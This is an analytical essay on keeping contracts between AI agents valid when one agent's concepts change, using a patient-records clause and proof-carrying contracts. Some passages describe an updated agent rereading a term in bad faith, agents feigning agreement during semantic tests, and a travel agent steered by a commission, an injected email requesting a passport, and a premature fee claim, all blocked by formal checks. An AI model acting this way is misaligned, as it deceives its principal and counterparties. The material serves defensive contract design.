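# Designing agreements between AI agents to survive ontology change

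## What happens to an agreement when a party's concepts change?

An AI agent is an AI system that can make and carry out agreements for someone, called its principal. Agents already send documents, make payments and book services for people and companies, and sometimes the other party is also an agent. The two agents then need terms that state what one will deliver, what the other will pay and what neither may do. They usually write these terms in ordinary language, which works only as long as both apply the words to the same things. If a developer retrains or replaces one agent's model, the new version may classify things differently, and a promise that was clear at signing may become ambiguous even though its wording hasn't changed.

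AI agents already make small agreements with each other. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, negotiating in natural language with no fixed protocol, and no human approved a deal before it closed. Sales like these are complete before any agent is retrained, so a later change in an agent's concepts doesn't affect them. It can affect promises that run for months or years, such as a promise of confidentiality.

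The United Nations commission on trade law has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting for states to enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent this attribution. Article 8 gives the user some protection if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. So someone is responsible if an agent misreads a promise, but these articles contain no test for whether the agent misread it.

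### Ontologies and updates

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts and categories it uses to represent the world. A simple booking program might represent only *patient*, *ward* and *appointment*. Nobody writes down a language model's ontology, so people have to infer it from how the model sorts cases. An update is any retraining, replacement or reconfiguration of an agent's model, and deployed models are updated often. Many updates leave the ontology unchanged. An ontology change is a change in the concepts themselves. *Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (2022), a paper on programs that repair logical theories, gives the example of the concept *cup* dividing into *glass* and *mug*.

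The protocols that carry messages between agents give no protection here. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that they standardise only the envelope. One agent can send another a well-formed request to book a flight to New York, and the protocol does not check that both mean the same thing by "book a flight" or "New York". FIPA-ACL, a standard from 2002, had a field for naming the ontology in use, but this was only a label and offered no way to align differing ontologies.

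### The patient-records agreement

Suppose a hospital uses agent A and an analytics firm uses agent B. The agents agree that the firm will analyse the hospital's data and that B "will not pass patient records to third parties". When they sign, both agents have a single concept of a patient record, roughly the file the hospital keeps on a person.

Then the firm updates B. The new B has no single concept of a record and instead distinguishes files, summaries of files, synthetic patients (invented people whose statistics resemble those of the real ones) and models trained on the files. It also has a concept of sub-agents, other AI systems that it can rent to do part of its work. This concept affects the meaning of "third parties" more than that of "records".

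If the updated B sends a patient's file to another company, it clearly breaches the agreement, as it would have before the update. It is undecided whether B would also breach the agreement by sharing a model trained on the files or by letting a rented sub-agent read a summary.

Some trained models can reproduce the records they were trained on. The model itself is a large array of numbers with no files inside to open, which is a reason not to call it a record. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model further trained on 378,035 notes from 26,948 American patients. When prompted with what a person might learn from an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and practice), the model repeated training text word for word in 95.9% of its outputs, though 36% of the matching text was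 template wording that revealed nothing about the patient. When prompted with only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, it repeated very little and revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. Whether sharing such a model amounts to passing on records therefore seems to depend on who receives it and what they already know, which B's old concept of a record did not account for.

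Human institutions disagree about this case too. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. A few months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and expected regulators to diverge, in a commentary titled *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

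PhysioNet, a repository that gives researchers access to hospital data, has had to interpret a promise very like B's. Its users agree, "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else." The rule in PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) is that researchers should treat any model derived from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, as sensitive and share it only under the same agreement as the records.

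It is unclear whether a summary counts as a record and whether the rented sub-agent counts as a third party. On the first question, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, state that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. In an example close to the situation of A and B, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying people. If the recipient works on the sender's behalf, the answer for both depends on the sender's means. A sub-agent following B's orders for the hospital's purposes would fall under this second rule, so a summary that is personal data for the hospital remains personal data for the sub-agent.

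The same relationship has the opposite effect on the second doubt. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, does not count a processor (someone who handles data on another's behalf) as a third party. If the clause uses "third party" in the European legal sense, B may have kept its promise. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), however, treats sending the data to an outside service through an API (a connection between programs) as sharing it with third parties. The same notice nonetheless lists conditions for researchers who use cloud services: no retention of the data, no training on it and no human review.

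These examples all involve people interpreting statutes and research licences, so they can't be used to predict how an AI agent would decide. But they make it implausible that A and B could have avoided the problem just by reading their clause more carefully.

### A term as a function from cases to verdicts

A term is a word or phrase in an agreement whose application decides whether a party has complied. One can treat it as a function. Let $C$ be the set of all possible cases. Each party has its own function,

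$$f_A, f_B : C \to \{\text{complied}, \text{breached}\}.$$

The parties cannot compare their functions over the whole of $C$. At best, $f_A(c) = f_B(c)$ for every $c$ in the set $E$ of cases they expect, which does not establish that the functions match outside $E$.

An update to B can damage the agreement in two ways. It can replace $f_B$ with a function that gives a different verdict on some case in $E$. Or it can keep all those verdicts but raise cases outside $E$, for instance because B can now train models and rent sub-agents. The parties' functions may have differed on these new cases from the beginning without anyone having checked.

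We can split B's function into two steps, $f_B(c) = r(d(c))$, where $d$ describes the case in B's concepts and $r$ is the rule that turns the description into a verdict. An ontology change replaces $d$. The old rule accepts descriptions like "a record went to a third party" but not "trained weights went to a customer", so B gets no verdict if it applies the rule honestly to the trained model.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) defines meaning in almost this way. A term's meaning for an agent is the pattern of the agent's verdicts (assent, dissent or neutral) on a stock of shared events, so two agents' meanings can be compared without looking inside either model. To produce a small example of divergence, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same 3-billion-parameter language model on 150 content-moderation examples each,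 with different mixes of labels, and then asked both to apply six terms, including *harmful* and *spam*. The copies disagreed 5.3% of the time. Because the divergence was deliberate, this figure doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary update, but it does show that light retraining can change a model's verdicts while the words stay the same.

However, under a definition by verdicts, the test will not detect an ontology change that leaves every tested verdict the same. Such a change will do no harm until a new kind of case comes up.

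### Splits, merges and lost referents

B's concept of a record has split into several concepts, and the clause could now refer to any of them. B may share the model if the clause covers only files, but not if it covers everything derived from files. A split at least loses no information, because the new B can still pick out whatever the old B called a record, provided someone decides which of the new concepts to combine.

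Two concepts can also merge. Suppose the agreement lets B publish hospital statistics but not patient records, and a later update merges *patient record* and *hospital statistics* into *health data*. B now describes both in the same way, so it will either withhold the statistics or release the records. A merge is harder to undo than a split. *Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* reports a similar problem in formal theories, where removing a concept loses information that adding a concept later does not restore.

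Finally, a concept can lose its referent. The firm might rebuild B so that it uses the hospital's data to adjust one large statistical model of the population, then deletes the data. B's ontology would no longer contain records of individual patients. Read literally, the clause could no longer be breached, because B would have no records to pass on, even though the model may be able to reproduce much of what the hospital wanted kept private. An agent's goals can lose their referents in the same way, which de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

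### New beliefs, plain breaches and bad faith

B's verdicts can change even when its concepts stay the same. Suppose B sends files every week to a laboratory that it believes is part of the hospital. B might learn that the laboratory was always a separate company, or that the hospital has since sold it. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* distinguishes belief revision, in which the agent works out which old beliefs to discard to make room for a new one, from belief update, in which it works out what must have changed in the world. The agreement still works in both cases, because B applies the same function to a corrected case and A will reach the same verdict once it has the new information.

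A plain breach is different because B knows that the file is a record and that the buyer is a third party, and sells the file anyway. The remedy is enforcement. For example, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, let an agent's action run only if the agent first supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action respects the contract. They concede that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that gets the parties' intentions wrong. Enforcement also cannot supply a meaning for "record".

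Bad-faith rereading is the hardest case to tell from an honest ontology change. Suppose B's concepts still plainly cover the trained model, but the firm would earn money by sharing it, so B claims that since the update "record" has meant only files. A sees the same text, a recent update and a new verdict, just as it would if B's concepts had really changed. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume honest answers, and that an agent could feign agreement during a test and switch later. They thought this was probably beyond the systems of early 2026, but that offers little reassurance for a contract meant to outlast several updates. One rough check is whether B keeps to its new distinction when doing so hurts the firm. For example, A could describe a case where someone else trained a model on the firm's confidential files and passed it around, and ask whether B agrees that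 no files were shared.

### The mechanisms and the tests

An interpreter is whatever decides how a term applies to a case. It may be one of the parties, a third model, a person or a program. So far A and B have each acted as their own interpreter, which is why an update to B could disrupt the agreement.

The parties can keep the agreement stable in four ways. They can appoint a frozen interpreter, a model fixed at signing with its prompt and settings, whose verdicts both accept. Ciliberto and colleagues use one for judgements that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how institutions could restart a stored AI system to judge new situations by their original values. The parties can also attach an anchor set, a list of cases with agreed verdicts that fixes what the terms mean. They can write in a trigger, a condition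 that obliges them to review the agreement. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), for example, when an agent has a major update, the parties must either consent to move its active contracts to the new version or end them. Finally, they can add a sunset clause, which ends the agreement on a set date unless they renew it.

When an update triggers a review of the agreement, the parties can confirm the existing text, which is called re-ratification, or change it, which is called renegotiation. An interim rule governs the agreement until they do either.

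Five tests apply to each mechanism:

- Fidelity to what the parties agreed. Sending a file to another company has to come out as a breach, whatever has happened to B. For the trained model there may be no original verdict to be faithful to, because neither party thought of the case, and one can only go by the evident purpose of keeping patients' details from strangers.
- A definite verdict. B needs to know before it shares the model whether it may. A mechanism that returns "it depends" leaves the parties where they were.
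- Room to adapt. The firm will want to go on improving B, and some new distinctions are better than the old ones: a synthetic patient who matches no real person is arguably no record at all. This test pulls against fidelity.
- Cost, which includes money and delay and also any updates that the firm puts off in order to keep the agreement valid.
- Resistance to manipulation. The party that gains from a particular verdict may try to get it by timing an update, by choosing which examples go on the list, or by describing the case to the interpreter in a slanted way.

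## Can an old term be translated into new concepts?

An update to B need not disturb the agreement if B can translate its new concepts back into its old ones. The update replaces $d$, B's way of describing a case $c$, with a new function $d'$, and the old rule $r$ may not accept the new descriptions. But if some function $\phi$ turns new descriptions into old ones, B can go on using the old rule:

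$$f_B(c) = r(\phi(d'(c))).$$

The parties then need no special clause, provided that such a $\phi$ exists and B can find it.

### Mapping a new model onto an old one

De Blanc considered agents with goals rather than contracts, but the difficulty is the same. One agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. After it learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects in its model and may not appear there at all, so the agent can't use the old definition to identify which states of the new model meet its goal.

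De Blanc's procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves probabilistically to its next state, which produces an observation, also probabilistically. The map $\phi$ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. A second map, $\psi$, goes from old to new.

A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. Start in a state of the new model, translate it with $\phi$, let the old model predict the effect of an action $x$, and translate the prediction back with $\psi$. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Let the matrices $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the old and new transition probabilities for action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ hold the observation probabilities. The procedure looks for the maps that minimise

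$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best maps from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The map split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second square (probability 0.503) and the old third square (0.496).

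That split does no harm here because the agent doesn't care about the middle of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the middle square would have counted as about half a success. A contract term translated this way could make sharing a trained model half a breach, and B would still not know whether it may share the model.

De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same, and de Blanc leaves open what to do when they change. B's update gave it a new action, renting sub-agents, so the method doesn't cover B's case. It is also unclear how to write a language model's concepts as a list of states, which the method requires.

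De Blanc considers and rejects one way around the problem, defining the agent's goal entirely by its own observations. These don't change with the model, but the agent might tamper with its sensors instead of changing the world. The idea is more promising for an agreement, because the two parties keep separate evidence and neither can easily tamper with the other's.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a die, that a model uses to explain its observations but that is not directly observed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, whatever concepts the other agent uses. They consider two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and define two conditions on a latent variable $\Lambda$.

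- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, that is, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Two batches of rolls of the same die resemble each other only because of the die's bias. Once an agent knows the bias, one batch tells it nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. One can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of its frame.

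A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly qualifies. Take two chunks of the gas some distance apart, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of their molecules. Either chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, $X_1$ gives almost no further information about $X_2$.

The theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to every combination of the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each agent's latent variable, $\Lambda_A$ or $\Lambda_B$, mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Under these assumptions, A can guarantee that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$, for every $\Lambda_B$ that B might use, if and only if $\Lambda_A$ is also redundant.

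To prove the exact case, suppose $\Lambda_A$ is redundant, so that $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and fix a value of $\Lambda_B$. Since $\Lambda_B$ mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Both equal $\Lambda_A$, so $\Lambda_A$ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Fixing $\Lambda_B$ therefore fixes $\Lambda_A$. For the converse, suppose $\Lambda_A$ is a function of any mediating latent variable B might use. B could use $X_1$, which trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$, or it could use $X_2$. So $\Lambda_A$ must be a function of each of them alone, which means it is redundant.

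This also applies when one agent updates its ontology, with B before the update taking A's place and B after the update remaining B. An agent that switched to quantum physics and still predicted the two chunks of gas as well as before would need enough information to work out their temperature, even if it had no word for temperature. De Blanc's agent could then keep its goal.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more. It measures failures in bits. If neither observable leaves more than $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda_A$, and B's variable mediates to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, then

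$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty left about $\Lambda_A$ by someone who knows $\Lambda_B$. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. The variable is whether a batch contains mostly heads or mostly tails. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins the second batch is close to a toss-up, and for the rest the two batches almost always agree. A small average error can therefore hide a large error near a boundary, which is where parties to a contract tend to have their disputes.

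The assumption of equal predictions is hard to meet because firms usually update agents to make them predict better, and the theorem can fail badly when predictions are only nearly equal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents watching a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other is almost certain that the output is random, and each gives the other's theory a tiny probability. Only about 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the second's is empty. A later addition to the post proves that latents constructed in a particular way stay close, but the bound loosens as the number of variables grows. Some readers replied that the agents' concepts ought to differ because their pictures of the world are very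 different. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who signed a contract with one of the agents before its view changed.

### Two terms compared

Suppose the agreement also obliges the hospital to pay the firm, and both keep a ledger. Let $X_1$ be the hospital's ledger and $X_2$ the firm's. "Amount paid" is redundant, because either ledger shows that the hospital paid, say, €40,000. It doesn't quite mediate, since the ledgers also share the date and the reference number. But the first half of the proof used only the redundancy of $\Lambda_A$ and the mediation of $\Lambda_B$, so any concepts with which the updated B fully explains why the ledgers match must contain the amount. B might split payments into deposits, instalments and refunds, and the amount would still follow from them. If B merged its concepts until the amount no longer followed from them, they couldn't fully explain the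 match, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

Clerical errors weaken this result. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives a calculation for a single yes-or-no entry, with both answers equally likely. If a random answer replaces one party's entry 1% of the time, the two entries still share 0.955 of a possible 1 bit of information. But neither party can compute anything informative from its own entry that is certain to match what the other computes, so no exact natural latent remains. The parties can restore it by comparing their ledgers and correcting the mismatches, which accountants already do.

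"Patient record" does much worse. Take the hospital's archive as $X_1$ and whatever B sends out as $X_2$. If B sends a copied file, the patient's name and hospital number appear in both places, and the old term works. If B sends a trained model, neither the archive nor the model's weights determine whether the model is a record. The answer may depend on the recipient, and redundancy fails because neither observable contains information about the recipient.

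Mediation also fails. The archive and the trained model resemble each other because both depend on medical facts about thousands of people. An agent could represent all those facts and predict both observables perfectly without classifying anything as a record or a non-record. The hospital chose that distinction for its own purposes, and an updated B does not need to make the same one.

"Amount paid" therefore comes closer, but its advantage depends on the bookkeeping. If the hospital pays partly in computing credits, they may be recorded as payment in one ledger and as a discount in the other. The two observables then differ, and the theorem doesn't show which to use.

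### The drafting lesson and its price

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for natural latents and name them. For a contract, this means defining duties in terms of things that each party can establish from its own evidence and that any competent model of that evidence has to represent, such as sums, dates and the number of files delivered. The theorem only guarantees that a translation exists. The parties still have to find out which words refer to natural latents, and a language model has no list of its latent variables for them to check.

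Coarse terms are also safer than fine ones. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the sequel to *Two Classical Answers*, covers two observers who each see a long run of results from the same biased die. The exact bias explains everything their runs have in common, but however long the runs are, either observer would still learn about half a bit more about it from the other's run. This is because doubling the data always halves the variance of the estimate. In the coin example, the coarser variable "mostly heads or mostly tails" left only 0.058 bits to gain. A clause that requires "at least 95% of files delivered" is likely to translate better than one that makes the fee depend on the exact quality of the data.

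The same post derives a stranger result for pairs of correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. The penalty on a concept that explains all the correlation rises toward half a bit for each observer as the two observers' evidence becomes more alike, and falls to zero only if their evidence is identical. The *Introduction* to the series calls the Gaussian setting a toy case, so these figures don't carry over to contracts. But the result is a reason to prefer one shared, reconciled document to two good estimates.

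To get this kind of stability, the parties may have to promise something other than what they care about. The hospital could replace "will not pass patient records to third parties" with "will not send any hospital number on the attached list outside the firm's network". Both parties could check the new term if they receive logs of the outgoing traffic, and an update to B is unlikely to affect it. But the term would also let B share a trained model that recites diagnoses without the numbers. Confidentiality, reasonable care and good faith are among the things most worth agreeing on, and none of them looks much like a natural latent.

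### What stays fixed when an agent discovers new possibilities

Natural latents concern old quantities in a new model. An update can also make an agent aware of possibilities it had never considered. Standard Bayesian updating only rules possibilities out, but *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) offers an economic theory of how an agent's beliefs should change when the set of possibilities grows.

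They build this set from the acts available to an agent and the consequences it knows about. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, each of the four original states splits in two, making eight. One of their examples of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans did not know as a risk of sex before the voyages to the Americas.

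Karni and Vierø assume that the agent's ranking of gambles over the old consequences stays the same, and that its preferences between acts that differ only on the old states do too. They prove that the relative likelihoods of the old states must then stay fixed. For any two old states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')} = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the probabilities before and after a new consequence comes to light. When a new act splits the states, the same rule holds for the groups of new states that replace them.

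Suppose B thinks that a transfer of files will end safely with probability 0.9 and in a leak with probability 0.1. B then learns of a third possible outcome, in which the files stay put but a model trained on them recites parts of them, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.08, so a safe transfer is still nine times as likely as a leak. The theory does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's starting probabilities either.

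This is a theory of beliefs and preferences, so it bears on the meaning of terms only by analogy. It suggests that B should keep its judgements about the old cases, including how serious they are relative to each other, and treat the new cases as undecided. If the hospital and the firm set their price by the risk of a leak, they can keep their old comparisons but have to price the new risk from scratch. B may sometimes have to revise its old judgements too, because a discovery can be evidence about old possibilities. For example, someone who learns that models memorise their training data may also start to worry more about summaries. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the result to cover discoveries that rule out states the agent had thought possible.

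### Do different models share concepts?

If AI models tended to arrive at the same concepts, most updates would do little harm. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. Wentworth and Lorell cite that work as evidence that convergence is largely the default.

Later measurements support a weaker claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with network size for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. The models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Two models could therefore both place a record next to its summary, yet only one of them might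 classify the summary as a record.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims one of the strongest forms of agreement, while its evidence, the overlap between neighbours, concerns one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of models and found that measured alignment fell substantially as the test required closer agreement. Synonyms are a more direct test of shared meaning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that topically related concepts clustered together robustly in three of four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so in only one. Words that often appear together in training text would produce this pattern without any deeper agreement about what they mean.

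In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report the experiment that bears most directly on verdicts. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models and compared the models' internal states with a score that is 1 when two models arrange the problems in the same way. The average score was 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after that point. In terms of $r(d(c))$, the models seem to describe a case similarly and then use the description differently. Pairs of models were slightly more alike on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906).

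Some of the similarity does not come from learning. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the problems were school mathematics, science and common sense rather than contract terms, so the exact numbers may not hold for current agents. The experiment also compared different models, and a model is probably more similar to its own updated version.

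Even so, a high similarity score doesn't show that two agents will agree on an edge case, because it averages over many inputs, most of them ordinary. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), language models judged what an automated verifier can check. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.99 out of 1 on clear cases. It collapsed on borderline cases, where each model leaned consistently in its own direction, one claiming too much and another too little. The instructions forbade hedging, which may explain why the models sounded confident, but not why each had its own bias. An update that changed such a bias would reverse verdicts on exactly the cases the parties had not discussed.

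Having one agent explain its concept to the other in words may not fully close this gap. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that some concepts, many of them connected with identity and social groups, don't pass fully from one model to another in this way. The limits depend on who receives the explanation. People agree well on some of these concepts, but human annotators barely agree on whether a text is balanced and free from bias (0.21 on the same kind of scale), a concept that models pass on well. Two agents could therefore share an understanding of "balanced" that a human judge would not recognise.

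## Can formal terms held outside the agents avoid the problem?

Two agents that may not share a concept can try to write an agreement that doesn't depend on either agent's concepts. They keep a common record of events, such as payments made and documents sent, and write their terms as exact conditions on that record. A program checks whether the record meets the conditions. In the notation $f_B(c) = r(d(c))$, the common record replaces B's description $d$ and the written conditions replace B's rule $r$, so an update to B changes neither the record nor the conditions.

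Ciliberto and colleagues describe proof-carrying contracts, in which the parties write a goal and a set of clauses that must hold at every instant while the contract runs. The agent is paid once it proves that it has reached the goal. The parties also set an expiry date, after which the client gets a refund, and list the actions open to the agent and every way each action could change the record.

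The agent needs a separate proof for each action. Let $K(s)$ mean that the record $s$ satisfies the clauses, and let $M_a(s,s')$ mean that action $a$ could change the record from $s$ to $s'$. Before the agent can take action $a$, it must prove that

$$\forall s'\;\big(M_a(s,s') \Rightarrow K(s')\big)$$

for every compliant record $s$ that fits what the agent can see. It must also prove that $M_a$ allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that the description doesn't cover would pass trivially, because it would have no outcomes that could break a clause. The system writes out the statement itself, so the agent can't prove an easier one instead, and a small program checks the proof. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is easy, and the agent does the hard part.

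### The travel contract

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model that the parties fixed at signing. In symbols, the clauses are

$$\text{spent} \le 2000 \;\wedge\; \text{disclosed} \subseteq \{\text{consulate}\} \;\wedge\; \text{rating}(h) \ge 7 \text{ for every booked hotel } h.$$

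The goal is a booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. The family also deposits the agency's €300 fee. If the agent proves the goal has been met, the agency receives the fee without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without this proof, the family gets the €300 back.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that doesn't behave well. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the booking satisfies the clauses because the hotel has no rating yet. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books the first night at the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. This proof is simple arithmetic, since the agent has committed nothing so far and 900 is less than 2,000. It could also book two more nights at €500, bringing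 the total to €1,900. A fixed limit of €600 a night would have protected the budget too, but it would have ruled out this trip.

The agent then reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unknown address. It can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate, so the passport isn't sent. It also tries to collect the €300 while the visa is pending, and fails. Once the visa is granted and the last nights are booked, the same request succeeds.

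The amount "spent" counts each booking at its maximum possible cost, which the system records before it sends the payment instruction. A charge that arrives after the contract ends therefore still falls within the €2,000. The refund covers only the deposit, so if the contract expires with two nights booked, the family may still have to pay for those nights.

### Replacing the agent's model

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. They also checked their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The theorem assumes that the checker is sound, that the descriptions of the actions are complete and that the agent can't act outside the system, but it assumes nothing about how the agent reasons.

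The agency can therefore replace its agent's model on the tenth day without changing the test of compliance. The Belvedere still has a 5, and €1,100 of the budget remains, even if the new model has merged hotels and hostels into one concept of accommodation.

An ontology change could still affect whether the agent finishes the job. The new model has to write its requests in the contract's vocabulary and find the proofs, and if it does this badly, the system will reject its requests until the contract expires. A change that might have caused a breach under an ordinary agreement would therefore cause a failed trip under this one. That is usually better for the family, because a delayed booking is easier to fix than a passport sent to a stranger.

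New abilities are a harder problem. The parties fix the list of actions at signing, so an updated agent that has learned to rent sub-agents can't use them under the contract. This prevents the agent from bringing about many cases outside $E$, the set of cases the parties expected. But the added fidelity makes the contract less adaptable, because the agency would have to renegotiate before it could use a better method.

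The theorems are proved and an implementation exists, but Ciliberto and colleagues have not evaluated the system in practical use. They want a future evaluation to measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and what resources the whole process uses. Because a system that rejected every request would never break a clause, the evaluation should count completed tasks as well as violations.

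### From the record to the world

A proof about the record protects the family only if the record matches the world and the clauses cover what the family cares about. Let $\rho(w,s)$ mean that the record $s$ correctly describes the world $w$. Ciliberto and colleagues call the first requirement fidelity: $\rho(w,s)$ must remain true as the world and the record change. They call the second adequacy:

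$$\rho(w,s) \wedge K(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(w),$$

where $\text{Safe}(w)$ means that the world has the property the parties want to protect.

For the budget, simple arithmetic shows that the formal terms are adequate. If the payment provider never charges more than the limit on each instruction, and the record contains every limit, actual charges can't exceed the recorded total. Everyone knows what the provider has promised, though it might break that promise.

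Bookings are less simple. A "booked" entry could mean that the hotel issued a confirmation or that it is still holding the room. If the hotel sends a confirmation on Monday and cancels on Tuesday, the entry remains true in the first sense but becomes false in the second. A signature on the confirmation proves who sent it, but not that the hotel is still holding the room. Ciliberto and colleagues list this problem under "agreed meaning". The parties have to decide what an entry describes before anyone can check whether it is accurate.

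The parties can also prove adequacy for the wrong $\text{Safe}$. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. They suggest that another AI system, a "formalizer", could draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for outcomes that comply but that nobody wants. The formalizer would probably catch the mismatched dates, but it is less likely to catch a problem that depends on a concept nobody has yet, because its own ontology is also fixed at about the time of signing.

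### Formalising "patient record"

The hospital's clause resembles the passport clause, so the parties could start from that. Let $R$ be the set of files in the hospital's archive, $P$ the set of permitted recipients, and $\text{Sent}$ the record of which items went to whom. The clause might be

$$\text{for every } (x,y) \in \text{Sent}:\quad x \notin R \;\text{ or }\; y \in P.$$

If B tries to send a patient's file to another company, it can't prove that the clause will still hold, so the file doesn't go out. But B could change one character in the file and send the altered version, which isn't in $R$. The travel contract avoids this problem because the agency's agent never sees the contents of the passport and can only ask the system to send it. B can't be restricted in the same way because it has to read the patients' files to analyse them.

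A stricter draft would replace "$x \notin R$" with "nobody used a file in $R$ to produce $x$". A program can check this if the tools log the inputs to every output. The new clause covers edited copies, summaries and trained models. But it also covers the average length of a hospital stay, which the hospital may be happy for the firm to publish.

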